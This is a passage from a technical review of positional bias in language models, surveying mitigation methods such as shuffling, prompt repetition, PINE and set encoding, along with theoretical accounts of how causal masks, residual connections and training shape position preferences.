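| Mistral-7B | 7.2 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 8.6 | 12.0 |

The added sentence lowered the score slightly in four of the five models. Incremental summarisation raised the score in all four open models, and hierarchical summarisation in three of them, but neither helped GPT-3.5.

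These gains may have little to do with positional bias. The documents averaged about 11,300 tokens, but the Llama-2 models could take in only 4,000, and Xgen and Mistral 8,000. With the plain prompt, these models received only part of a long document, while separate calls let them process all of it. GPT-3.5 could take in 16,000 tokens, enough for most of the documents, and did not improve.

The results also depended on the type of document. Hierarchical summarisation improved the word-pair score on scientific papers in all four open models, perhaps because they have clearly divided sections. On news articles, both methods lowered a separate fact-matching score in all five models. Ravaut and colleagues write that the methods seem to harm summaries outside science, but on government reports, incremental summarisation raised the word-pair score in every model and lowered the fact-matching score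 in three.

A later test with a stronger model, GPT-4o, gave more discouraging results. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) measured how well the source documents supported the statements in the model's summaries. Hierarchical and incremental summarisation both did worse than the plain prompt on every dataset. The incremental method mostly kept content from the first or last document, so it replaced neglect of the middle with a different bias. Having the model summarise the documents in every possible order and then merge the results also did worse than the plain prompt. The merging step may be partly responsible, because it gives the model another long list of texts to read in some order.

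Results on summarization are only a rough guide to choosing from a list. A summary has to keep material from many blocks, and each extra step can lose or distort some of it, while a choice among products only has to keep the right one at each step. Separate stages did help in the selection tests by Lin and colleagues mentioned earlier.

### Sampling the same order repeatedly

Self-consistency is another common way to make a model more reliable. The user asks the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words, and takes the most common answer. This works well for short mathematics problems, where the model's mistakes vary but different lines of reasoning often reach the same correct answer.

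If the list stays in the same order, every sample has the same positional bias. Suppose that for one ordering the model picks the correct candidate 40% of the time and the first candidate, which is wrong, 60% of the time. A majority vote over nine answers is then right only 27% of the time. More samples make the result worse, because the vote becomes more likely to select the candidate the model chooses most often in that order.

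Byerly and Khashabi (2026), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short!*, tested self-consistency on long inputs. They took eight samples per question from each of eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, on seven tasks such as summarising meetings and answering questions about stories. Only 3 of the 56 combinations of model and task improved significantly. On the summaries, a word-overlap score fell significantly in 19 of 24 cases, but a score assigned by GPT-4o fell significantly in only five.

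The researchers then varied the position of the relevant passage among 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages. When they asked models to name the passage containing the answer, self-consistency cut the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B by 20% to 25%. With 30 passages and the relevant one at the end, all eight samples were wrong nearly 60% of the time, so no voting method could have recovered the right answer in those cases. Overall accuracy in this task also changed by up to 20% depending on whether the question came before the passages, after them, or in both places. In all three formats, accuracy still fell sharply when the relevant passage came late in a long input.

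Positional bias may not explain all of the damage. The comparison answers used the model's most likely word at each step, while the samples used a good deal of randomness, which can itself lower quality. In six of the seven tasks, GPT-4o also picked the best of the eight answers, so its judgement affected the results. The remaining task used multiple-choice questions and a majority vote. On that task, seven of the eight models' scores changed by a point or less, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 6.0 points.

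Repeated sampling can still improve a ranking if the samples are combined carefully. Do and colleagues had GPT-4o produce eight rankings of 100 films. Picking the ranking that overlapped most with the others raised the ranking-quality score from 37.0 to 40.3. Their method has the model rank the eight lists repeatedly, then scores each film by its place in every list. It reached 42.3. They did not measure whether either method reduced the effect of position.

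### Shuffling before each call

Permutation self-consistency reorders the list before each call. A candidate that comes first in one call may come tenth in the next, so a preference for the first position helps different candidates each time and partly cancels out.

Suppose B is the best of three products, and a model gives A a score of 5, B a score of 6 and C a score of 3. The model then adds 2 points to whichever product is listed first and chooses the one with the highest total.

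| Order shown | Totals | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A 7, B 6, C 3 | A |
| B, C, A | B 8, C 3, A 5 | B |
| C, A, B | C 5, A 5, B 6 | B |

If the user repeats the order A, B, C, A wins every time. Across the three rotations, B wins by two votes to one. But if the bonus for first place were 4 points, each product would win once. Position would no longer favour any product, but the votes wouldn't show which one is best. Averaging the totals would still identify B, because each product receives the bonus once. A user can average the model's probabilities in the same way, but only if they can see those probabilities and not just the choices.

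Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, developed the method for ranking whole lists. They shuffle the list m times and collect a ranking σ_i from each call. The final answer is the ranking σ that disagrees with them least:

σ* = the ranking σ that minimises d(σ₁, σ) + … + d(σ_m, σ)

Here d is the number of pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite orders. If three calls return B-A-C, B-C-A and A-B-C, the best compromise is B-A-C, which differs from each of the others on one pair.

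With m = 20, the method improved all seven models tested on all three sorting tasks. In one task, the models sorted ten arithmetic expressions by value, and a score of 100 meant perfect agreement with the correct order. GPT-3.5's score rose from 64.0 to 75.2 and GPT-4's from 83.5 to 89.6. On the sorting tasks, the combined ranking was also better than the best of the twenty individual rankings. When GPT-4 ranked twenty search results by relevance, its scores rose by 3.7 to 6.6 points in four tests.

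RankVicuna, the exception, barely improved in two tests and became slightly worse in two others. Its developers had already trained it on shuffled lists, so it probably had less positional bias left to cancel. Changing the randomness of the models' word choices had little effect, which also suggests that the gains came from the reordering.

Tang and colleagues also prove that the combined ranking approaches the true one as m grows. They assume that the model always gets some pairs right and orders everything else at random. Real models also make systematic mistakes, and shuffling can't remove a mistake that a model makes in every order.

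The 2026 study of decision models tested shuffling on a newer system and found that it mainly made accuracy more consistent. Across seven datasets, the gap between average and worst-case accuracy narrowed but did not close, from 10.4 points with one order to 7.0 with two, 5.0 with four and 3.5 with eight. Average accuracy rose only from 67.9% to 68.7%.

On questions with ten options, rotating the list worked less well than shuffling it. Ten rotations left a difference of 8.7 points, compared with 7.8 for eight random shuffles. The rotations put every option in every position once but mostly keep the same neighbours together, so they cannot cancel effects that depend on which option follows which. Estimating the model's average preference for each position and dividing it out of the probabilities increased the overall difference from 10.4 to 12.5 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that most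 of this model's order effects varied from question to question, and a single correction for all questions can't address those.

### Showing the prompt twice

Repeating the whole prompt is a simple way around the causal mask. In the second copy, the first candidate comes after a complete copy of the list and the question, so the model can use both when it processes that candidate again. Some asymmetry remains, because the last candidate in the second copy still has more text before it than the first candidate does.

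In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this on seven commercial and open models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. They told the models not to reason before answering. Repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 model-test combinations and never significantly reduced it. Their threshold for significance was lenient, but chance alone would produce only three or four such improvements.

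The pattern of gains fits the causal-mask explanation. In multiple-choice tests, repetition helped more when the options came before the question than when they came after it. With the options first, the model can use the question when it processes the options only if the prompt is repeated. In an artificial test that asked for the 25th name in a list of fifty, repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.3% to 97.3%. A control prompt, padded with full stops to the same length as the repeated one, did not improve accuracy.

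Repeating only the question helps much less. It barely changed the Wikipedia results in *Lost in the Middle*, and *Asking Again and Again* (2024) reports that it neither improved nor reduced performance on three question-answering datasets. The passages still appear only once, so the early ones still come before all the later ones.

None of these tests moved the correct answer through different positions, so they show better accuracy but don't directly show less positional bias. Most of the benefit disappeared when Leviathan and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning. Repetition then produced 5 significant improvements, 1 loss and 22 results with no clear difference. The researchers point out that models often begin their reasoning by restating parts of the prompt, which may have much the same effect as repeating it.

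Smaller models may benefit less consistently from repetition. Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, found that it raised Qwen2.5-3B's average accuracy over seven tests from 66.9% to 68.5% but lowered its MMLU score from 62.5% to 60.3%. They also developed a version that repeats only about 15% of the prompt, using a small trained network to predict which tokens the model would assign the lowest probability. Average accuracy was 68.3%, nearly as high as with full repetition, and the model stored about 40% less information while it answered.

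### Hiding the candidates from each other

Repetition lets the model use every other option when it processes one, while tree attention makes it process each option separately. Liu and colleagues changed the attention mask so that each option's tokens could attend to the question and to earlier tokens of the same option, but not to the other options. They also gave every option the same starting position number. The model therefore computed exactly the same result for each option regardless of their order, and compared the options only in the last step.

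When the researchers applied the new mask to a model they had trained with the ordinary one, order effects disappeared and average accuracy fell only from 67.9% to 66.8%. The weights had not changed, which is direct evidence that a model's order effects depend on which parts of the input each part can attend to, as well as on the weights. A second model, trained with the new mask from the start, matched the original 67.9%.

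Users can't make this change through a prompt, because it requires control over the software that runs the model. These models were also small and designed to pick an option in a single step. The change may not work as well in a chatbot that writes out its comparisons, because such a model may need to read each candidate in relation to the others.

### What each method costs

The table shows the work needed to choose one of twenty candidates. A "description read" is one candidate's text appearing once in a prompt. The last column gives the number of steps that must happen one after another.

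| Method | Calls | Descriptions read | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain prompt | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Whole prompt repeated | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| Five groups of four, then a final | 6 | 25 | 2 |
| Eight samples of the same order | 8 | 160 | 1 |
| Five shuffles | 5 | 100 | 1 |
| Twenty shuffles | 20 | 400 | 1 |
| Groups and final, in every rotation | 25 | 105 | 2 |

Each call also includes the instructions and any other background, such as the customer's history, so methods with many short calls cost more than the third column shows. Eight samples of the same order can cost less than it shows, because some software processes an unchanged prompt once and reuses the result.

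Combining small groups with rotation looks attractive in theory. With five groups of four, each group needs four calls and the final needs five, for a total of 5 × 4 + 5 = 25 calls. Every candidate then appears in every position within its group, and every winner appears in every position in the final. This takes about a quarter of the reading required for twenty shuffles of the full list. The outcome could still depend on which candidates share a group.

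Repeating the prompt needs no extra calls, but attention computation grows with the square of the input's length. Widjaja and colleagues note that a full second copy quadruples this computation and doubles the memory needed to store the input. For their fairly short prompts, the total computation for reading the input only doubled, because attention was a small part of it. Leviathan and colleagues measured no increase in response time except in Claude models given very long prompts.

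The first few shuffles give most of the benefit. In tests by Tang and colleagues, five shuffles achieved 67% of the improvement from twenty, and the calls can run at the same time. With twenty options, the decision model's gap between average and worst-case accuracy fell from 4.8 points to 2.6 with two orders, 1.9 with four and 1.3 with eight. Very long lists are harder to shuffle repeatedly. With 151 options on a single graphics card, the median response time was 41 milliseconds for one call, 44 for tree attention, 268 for eight shuffles and nearly 4.8 seconds for a full set of rotations.

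## Where position preferences come from

The experiments with tree attention suggest that a model's preference for certain positions may come partly from how transformers process a list. Recent mathematical work supports this by showing that even a network with random weights gives some positions more influence than others. Training then reshapes that pattern, and sometimes reverses it. Explanations of why prompts fail usually assume, as Zhang and colleagues did, that the model learned its preference from its training data.

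### How the causal mask favours early tokens

A transformer processes its input in a stack of layers. In each layer, every token gets a new representation, which mixes the representations of the tokens it attends to. From the second layer on, those representations already contain information from earlier tokens.

Take an input of three tokens, and suppose that each one attends equally to itself and to everything before it. The first token can use only itself, the second uses half of each of the first two, and the third uses a third of each token. After one layer, all three tokens therefore contribute equally to the last one, which the model uses to predict what comes next. In the second layer, the last token again takes a third of each representation. But the second representation is now half made up of the first token, and the third representation is one third made up of it. The first token's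 share is therefore

⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × ½ + ⅓ × ⅓ = 11/18, or 61%

The second token's share is 28% and the third's is 11%. After a third layer, the shares are about 79%, 18% and 4%.

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues prove that this drift also occurs when attention is unequal. The function that turns attention scores into weights never produces an exact zero, so every token keeps some link to the first. If P_t(j) is the share of token j after t layers, then for every token after the first

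P_t(j) ≤ C × (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t

Here C and ε are positive constants, with ε small enough to keep the bracketed term between 0 and 1. The limit therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of layers, and in an infinitely deep network the first token would have all the influence, regardless of the text's content. Letting each token attend only to a window of recent tokens slows this shift toward the first token but does not stop it.

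The researchers also trained small networks made of attention layers and a classifier. Each input contained eight labeled items, and the network had to give the label of the item that matched a query. The matching item was equally likely to be in any position during training. Adding layers still strengthened the networks' bias toward early items, so a transformer can develop this preference without any skew in its training data.

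### The influence formula

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives an exact formula for a long input with equal attention. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the input's length, so that x is near 0 at the start and 1 at the end. After H layers, its influence on the last token is

ρ_H(x) = (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

With one layer, the formula gives 1 everywhere, so all positions have equal influence. With two layers, a token at x can also reach the end through any token z that comes after it. Each z spreads its attention evenly over everything before it, which gives the token at x a share proportional to 1/z. Adding up these routes gives

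∫ from x to 1 of (1/z) dz = ln(1/x)

Each further layer repeats the integration and raises the power of the logarithm by one.

The area under the curve from 0 to a is the total influence of the first part of the input, up to position a:

share = a × [1 + ln(1/a) + (ln 1/a)²/2! + … + (ln 1/a)^(H−1)/(H−1)!]

For the first tenth of the input, a = 0.1 and ln(1/a) ≈ 2.303, so

one layer: 0.1 × 1 = 10%

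two layers: 0.1 × (1 + 2.303) = 33%

three layers: 0.1 × (1 + 2.303 + 2.651) = 60%

The share reaches 80% with four layers and 97% with six. The share of the second half of the input falls from 50% with one layer to 15% with two and 3% with three.

Language models use more than the opening words of their input, and some favour its end, so something else must counteract the causal mask. Models often have dozens of layers, and on this account the mask alone should make almost everything after the opening words irrelevant at that depth.

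### What favours late tokens

One counterweight is the residual connection, which adds each layer's input to its output, so a token's representation keeps some of its old content while taking in new content through attention. Let α be the share that comes from attention and 1 − α the share the token keeps. If α is one half in the three-token example, the shares after two layers are 32%, 24% and 44%. The first and last tokens have more influence than the middle one, which is a small version of the U-shape.

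In a network with H layers, the last token keeps a share of (1 − α)^H of the influence through this direct route. With 24 layers, that share is 29% when α = 0.05 but only about one part in 17 million when α = 0.5.

In Chowdhury's formula, the residual connections create a spike in influence only at the final token, while influence across the rest of the input still falls from beginning to end. The final token of a prompt usually belongs to the question or to a marker that opens the model's reply. Residual connections in this simplified model therefore can't explain why a real model would favour the last product in a list.

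Position encodings, which give the model information about where each token is, can produce a broader preference for late items. One kind, a decay mask, lowers the attention score between two tokens by an amount m for every position between them. Attention in a single layer then falls exponentially with distance. Over several layers, the causal mask pulls influence back toward the start. Wu and colleagues calculate that after t layers the most influential token is roughly this many positions back:

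t / (e^m − 1)

With m = 0.5, the peak is about 15 tokens back after ten layers and about 31 after twenty. Adding layers moves the peak toward the beginning of the input, and a stronger decay moves it toward the end.

Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Llama and Qwen models use, rotates a token's vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position. Under simplifying assumptions, this also reduces attention to distant tokens, but much more gradually than the decay mask does. In the small networks, both encodings weakened the bias toward early items, and the decay mask had the larger effect.

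### Networks before and after training

Chowdhury tested the theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, with random weights instead of its trained ones. The test measured how strongly a small change in each of 2,048 input tokens would affect the model's final output. Influence was already U-shaped across positions, and its ranking of positions had a correlation of 0.99 with the formula's. Influence had the same shape in untrained GPT-2 models.

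Removing RoPE made almost no difference. RoPE rotates the vectors that determine attention, but these are random before training, and rotating random vectors leaves them just as random. This kind of position encoding can affect the model only after training has given the vectors some structure.

Chowdhury then measured the fully trained Qwen2-0.5B on 200 documents. Training had spread the influence of the last token over the final 10% to 15% of the input and added spikes where one document ended and another began, but the dip in the middle remained. The ratio of the highest influence to the lowest rose from about 100 before training to about 1,000 afterwards. Chowdhury suggests that the middle is hard to strengthen because the signals that adjust a network during training travel back along the same weak routes.

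The evidence on training is limited to one small model and a run of 100 training steps in which the dip also deepened. Chowdhury leaves open whether training aimed specifically at the middle would remove the U-shape.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, developed a similar account and tested it on ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion weights. They identify three forces: the causal mask favours early tokens, while residual connections and many position encodings favour late ones. Their main change is to let the balance between attention and the residual connection vary from layer to layer. For layer t, they write

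R_t = (1 − λ_t) I + λ_t A_t

where A_t contains the attention shares, I leaves every token as it was, and λ_t is the weight given to attention. Multiplying these matrices over all layers predicts how much influence each position has on the last token.

They estimated λ_t from the size of the values passing through each trained model, then compared predicted and measured influence in 30 combinations of model and dataset. Influence would have to move by an average of 9% of the input's length to turn the predicted profile into the measured one. The figure was 62% for a theory without residual connections and 60% for one that set λ_t to one half in every layer. The poor result for one half fits the calculation above, in which a final token that keeps half of its content per layer soon loses nearly all of its direct influence.

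The researchers also tested the theory by strengthening or weakening the attention part of six models. The influence of early and late tokens changed in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

Chowdhury objects that weights measured in trained models cannot show what the architecture does on its own. The objection is fair, because λ_t may be a product of training. But for the five models with a decay mask, the researchers removed the text's content from the attention calculation and could still predict most of the profile using only the causal mask, the fixed decay and the measured λ_t.

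Other work gives reason to doubt that the U-shape is universal. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) shows that the causal mask can amplify early tokens and residual connections can preserve a preference for late ones, but that neither forces a U-shape by itself. The outcome also depends on the weights, the data and how the model produces its output.

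Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, found that when trained models predicted the next word of a short text, their preference for recent tokens grew from layer to layer, while their slight preference for early tokens faded. This is the opposite of the mask's drift toward early tokens. Scrambling the words barely changed the pattern. Training probably strengthens the preference for recent tokens because the next word usually depends on the words just before it.

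Influence also differs from accuracy. Herasimchyk and colleagues found a U-shaped influence profile in the base version of Qwen3-8B, yet Qwen3-8B's accuracy varied little between positions in the twenty-document test by Li and colleagues. A token in the middle may have little influence but still enough for the model to find the answer. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and accuracy to future work.

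### Evidence that training shapes the preference

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, tested whether models with the same architecture favour the same positions whatever they learn, as they would if architecture alone determined the preference. They trained two GPT-2 models and Llama-3.2 1B from random weights on memory tasks borrowed from psychology. Each input was a list of 64 nouns.

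In the free recall task, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order. In the running span task, it had to repeat the last n words, with n chosen at random from 1 to 7. The model therefore needed the kth word from the end in (8 − k)/7 of the trials, which is every trial for the last word but 14% for the seventh from last.

After training on free recall, the models recalled nearly every word but usually started from the beginning of the list. After training on running span, they recalled the latest words best. Training on both tasks together made the GPT-2 models' accuracy U-shaped, with the first and last words recalled best. Llama-3.2's accuracy stayed almost perfect, but it now began its recall from both ends of the list.

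The preference for late words thus followed the training task, which asked for those words more often. Free recall required every word equally, so the task did not explain the preference for early words. To test whether the architecture did, the researchers trained two other kinds of network on free recall. A recurrent network, which reads its input one word at a time, also started at the beginning. T5, whose encoder lets every token attend to those on both sides, was about equally likely to start anywhere. T5 differs from GPT-2 in other ways, but the result fits the theory that processing text in one direction favours its beginning.

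The early preference also depended on attention sinks, tokens usually at the start of the input that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Disrupting the layers with strong sinks removed the U-shape in the GPT-2 models but had no significant effect on running span. It also reduced free recall throughout the list, so the sinks seem to contribute to recall as well as to the early preference.

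Wu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on inputs in which the matching item was always first or last. Networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends, producing a U-shape. A network with a causal mask but no position encoding learned to favour only the beginning. The U-shape did not appear when the training data had no positional skew or was skewed in other ways.

The strongest evidence that data can set the direction of a bias comes from search models. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) studied dense retrievers, which turn queries and documents into vectors and match them by similarity. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models, each on about 41,000 queries, using four versions of the training set. In the first version, every answer was in the first third of a Wikipedia article. In the second it was always in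 the middle third, in the third it was always in the final third, and in the fourth the answers were evenly distributed.

All eight models came to favour whichever part of the document had contained the answers, including encoder models, which have no causal mask, and a version of TinyLlama with a causal mask but no position encoding. TinyLlama learned to favour the end, which the small network without position encoding had not learned to do. The limit found in that network evidently does not apply to larger models with residual connections.

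Evenly distributed answers reduced sensitivity to position by 56% to 87%, much as training on shuffled lists did in the 2024 shopping experiment. The researchers measured sensitivity as

1 − lowest score / highest score

across positions. For GPT-2-medium, it was 0.59 after training on early answers and 0.08 after balanced training. Some of the models' original tendencies survived, however. Before fine-tuning, the encoders had leaned slightly toward early text and the decoders, which do have a causal mask, toward late text.

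Real training data often has a similar skew. Yu, Han and Park point out that news articles put key information first, and that the relevant text in MS MARCO, a popular dataset for training search models, is concentrated near the start of documents. Chat models may therefore learn some of their position preferences from ordinary text. But these search models look for an answer within one document, while a shopping assistant compares separate candidates. None of these experiments traces a chat model's preference for certain list positions to particular training data.

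The evidence suggests that position preferences come from both architecture and training. The causal mask biases models toward early tokens even when the data is balanced, and training can strengthen that bias, replace it or add a preference for late tokens. Differences in training may be why models with broadly similar designs, such as Vicuna-13b and LongChat-13b, favour different positions.

### Letting documents attend to each other

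Researchers can also look for the source of the bias by changing parts of a trained model's calculation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, changed both parts that depend on order, the causal mask and the position encoding, and left the weights alone. Their method, PINE, works in three steps:

1. Every document can attend to every other document in both directions. Within a document, tokens still attend only to earlier ones, so word order keeps its meaning.
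2. The model calculates how much attention each document would give the others if there were no position encoding.
3. Each document treats itself as the last in the list and the others as if they stood in order of importance, with the most important nearest.

The model repeats this in every layer. It no longer uses the documents' original positions in the calculation, and the researchers prove that the output is the same for any order of the documents.

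One test of PINE had models judge which of two answers was better. On reasoning questions, Llama-3-70B was right 87.8% of the time when the better answer came first and 80.3% when it came second. With PINE, it was right 87.6% of the time in either order. The smaller Llama-3-8B scored 80.3% and 66.0% without PINE, and 73.4% in either order with it.

PINE clearly made the answers independent of order, but the paper probably overstates how much it improved scores. The paper reports gains of over 8 points for both models, compared with an ordinary test in which the order was random. A random order should give a score about midway between those for the two fixed orders, or 84.1% for the larger model and 73.2% for the smaller one. The reported random-order scores were 78.9% and 65.3%, below even those for the worse fixed order. Compared with the midpoints, PINE gained about 3.5 points in the larger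 model and almost nothing in the smaller one.

With twenty documents and one correct answer, PINE was 2.0 points less accurate than the ordinary model's average and took about eight times as long. But the ordinary model was much less accurate at some positions, a problem PINE avoided. A comparison with attention between documents switched off also supported the theory that causal attention and RoPE have opposing effects. Causal attention generally favoured distant documents, and RoPE favoured nearby ones.

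These results show that the bias enters through the mask and position encoding. A model's weights may contain a tendency to treat early and late items differently, but that tendency has no effect on the choice between documents unless either one indicates which document came first.

### Encoding the options as a set

*Positional Overload* (Kinder, Edman and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method, set encoding, to remove the order of multiple-choice options. Set encoding applies tree attention's two changes to ordinary chat models: the options share position numbers and cannot attend to each other. Text after the options can attend to all of them.

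The researchers tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on MMLU questions. They replaced the answer options' letters with bullet points, because a preference for the letter A would otherwise have remained. Set encoding removed the preference for particular positions in all four models. Without further training, it lowered accuracy by up to 10%. After a little training, accuracy was about the same with and without set encoding.

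They then tried to create a bias by fine-tuning the models on questions whose first option was always correct. With ordinary encoding, the models learned to choose the first option almost every time, and their accuracy fell to 25%, the same as guessing. With set encoding, the same skewed data did not affect accuracy. A model can learn a positional preference from skewed data only if it receives information about position.

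PINE allows attention between candidates and set encoding blocks it, a difference that seems to matter for harder comparisons. Wang and colleagues tested an earlier method that, like set encoding, blocks attention between documents and gives them all the same positions. Llama-3-8B scored 56.5% on the reasoning comparisons with that method and 73.4% with PINE.

Later work builds the same principle into other models. *Set-LLM* (2025) replaces the causal mask and ordinary position numbers with versions that ignore the order of the options. Removing them without replacement would make the model ignore the order of all the words too. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models via Shared Positions* (2026) applies shared positions and blocked attention to models that also process images. Its argument for complete order independence assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding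 could still cause small differences.

### Scaling one hidden channel

The mask and position encoding make the model's calculation depend on token order, but the model may then store information about order elsewhere. In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) looked for this information in the hidden states, the vectors that represent each token between layers. Each vector has thousands of entries, called channels.

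Researchers gave Mistral-7B a list of 50 identifier-value pairs and asked for the value of one identifier. In layers 2 to 8, they changed the attention mask so that the correct pair could attend only to itself, as though nothing came before it. Although they left the later layers unchanged, attention to the correct pair rose in layers 15 to 20, and accuracy improved wherever the pair appeared in the list. The early layers must have passed information about position to the later ones through the hidden states.

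To find a hidden-state channel that tracked position, the researchers fed each model 2,000 random strings and averaged the hidden states at each position. Because the strings had no consistent content, a channel whose average rose or fell steadily along the input was probably tracking position. They chose the ten smoothest such channels, tested each on 100 retrieval questions, and kept the one that worked best. They then multiplied it by 0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1, whichever gave the best results. The change affected only how the last token distributed its attention, and only in the middle layers.

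The method worked best in Gemma-7B on lists of 140 pairs. The table shows accuracy in percent by the position of the correct pair, for Gemma-7B and for the model in which the method failed.

| Model | Start | 25% | Middle | 75% | End | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, unchanged | 98.6 | 67.0 | 62.4 | 83.4 | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| Gemma-7B, scaled | 97.6 | 95.8 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 99.6 | 3.8 |
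| LLaMA-2-13B, unchanged | 74.2 | 39.0 | 70.4 | 84.4 | 86.8 | 47.8 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, scaled | 41.2 | 17.0 | 49.6 | 76.8 | 84.8 | 67.8 |

In Vicuna-7B, multiplying the channel by more than 1 shifted attention toward the beginning of the list, and multiplying it by a negative number shifted attention toward the end. This is good evidence that the channel helps cause the bias. In three models that the researchers checked for side effects, MMLU scores hardly changed.

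The largest gains came on the same kind of retrieval task that the researchers used to choose the channel. On 16 more varied long-text tasks, no model's average rose by more than 1.3 points. LLaMA-2-13B's losses also show that targeting one channel is not always safe or sufficient. Newer models such as Qwen2.5 already do almost perfectly on simple retrieval, which leaves little for the method to improve.

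The Mistral experiment helps explain why PINE has to change every layer. The causal mask supplies information about order, and by the middle of the network the tokens' representations already contain that information. Changing the mask only in the later layers would not remove it.

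## Whether a prompt can override the model's weights

Researchers who saw prompt changes fail have sometimes concluded that the bias is beyond the reach of any prompt. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, for example, called it an inherent bias of language models after two rewordings failed on GPT-3.5. A simple argument seems to support this conclusion:

1. Training fixes a model's preference for certain positions in its weights.
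2. A written prompt leaves the weights unchanged.
3. Therefore no written prompt can remove the preference.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a model's answer depends on its weights and its input together. If W stands for the weights, p for the added wording and x for the list and the question, then

answer = f_W(p, x)

A prompt can change a model's answer without changing its weights, which is why the same model can reply in French or in English on request. When Tang and colleagues asked models to write quizzes, adding one sentence to the prompt almost eliminated the uneven placement of correct answers in two of the models.

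The argument also needs the premise that, under any wording that keeps the model's answers accurate, the order of some lists will still affect the answer. The accuracy condition is necessary because a prompt that made the model reply "none" to everything would make order irrelevant, but the answers would be useless. The few wordings that researchers have tested cannot establish this premise, and the success of the soft prompts in the 2024 study counts against any version of it that covers all possible inputs.

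### Prompts that act like weight changes

It also matters less than it seems that a prompt doesn't change the weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) studied a transformer block, an attention layer followed by a small network that processes each token separately. The paper showed that running the block with some earlier text gives the same result as running it without that text but with slightly different weights.

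Suppose a token's vector is z after attention without the earlier text and z_C with it. The small network then multiplies this vector by a weight matrix W. To get the same product without the text, one can add to W the matrix

ΔW = W(z_C − z)zᵀ / ‖z‖²

because (W + ΔW)z = Wz_C. With single numbers in place of matrices, let W = 2, z = 1 and z_C = 1.5. Then ΔW = 1, and the new weight gives 3 × 1 = 3, the same as 2 × 1.5.

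*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to complete networks and to the more complicated blocks of models such as Gemma and Llama. In tests on two small Gemma 3 models, the model with altered weights and no prompt gave almost exactly the same output as the original model with the prompt, although the calculation became unstable at low numerical precision.

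Fixed weights therefore don't imply fixed behaviour, but the equivalence doesn't show that a prompt can produce the particular change needed to remove positional bias. The change a prompt produces also differs from token to token, while fine-tuning makes a single change that applies to every input.

### How a prefix affects one attention layer

The best candidate for the missing premise comes from *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023). The paper studies the effect of a prefix, which is anything placed before the content, whether a written instruction, a soft prompt, or trained vectors supplied separately to every layer.

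In an attention layer, token i gives each token j a score s_ij. The model turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_r exp(s_ir)

A prefix adds its own terms to the sum at the bottom but leaves exp(s_ij) as it was. If the prefix receives a share a of the attention, the other tokens divide the remaining 1 − a in the same proportions as before:

new A_ij = (1 − a) × A_ij

Suppose each candidate is a single token and three candidates have attention weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If a prefix takes half of the attention, the weights become 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The first candidate still gets three times as much attention as either of the others, and no prefix can change that ratio in this layer.

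The layer's output changes in an equally limited way. If t was the output without the prefix, and the prefix consists of one token that contributes the vector v, the new output is

new t = a × v + (1 − a) × t

The prefix shifts the output in a direction that does not depend on the content, although the content affects the size of the shift. A longer prefix provides more possible directions, at most one per prefix token.

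Petrov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in very small models. They trained a network with one attention layer to sort digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a trained prefix scored 0%. The network had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not change that attention pattern.

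Another small network had learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one and adding two. A prefix of a single trained vector could make it perform any one of them with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper network, a prefix could also combine two learned skills, sorting digits and adding one to each, with 93% accuracy, but it failed on a counting task that required a new skill.

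According to this theory, a prefix can bring out abilities that a model already has. A prompt's ability to remove positional bias would therefore depend on whether the model has already learned a way to compare candidates evenly. The soft prompts in the 2024 study suggest that Longchat and Vicuna had learned one, at least for citations.

### Why deeper layers escape the limit

The derivation assumes that the same token vectors enter the layer with and without the prefix. This can be true in the first layer. By the second layer, the vector of each content token that attended to the prefix contains some information from it.

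Petrov and colleagues worked out the scores in the second layer of a simplified network that contains only attention. Let α_i be the share of attention that token i gave the prefix in the first layer. The new score is

new s_ij = α_i α_j c + α_j(1 − α_i) g_i + α_i(1 − α_j) h_j + (1 − α_i)(1 − α_j) s_ij

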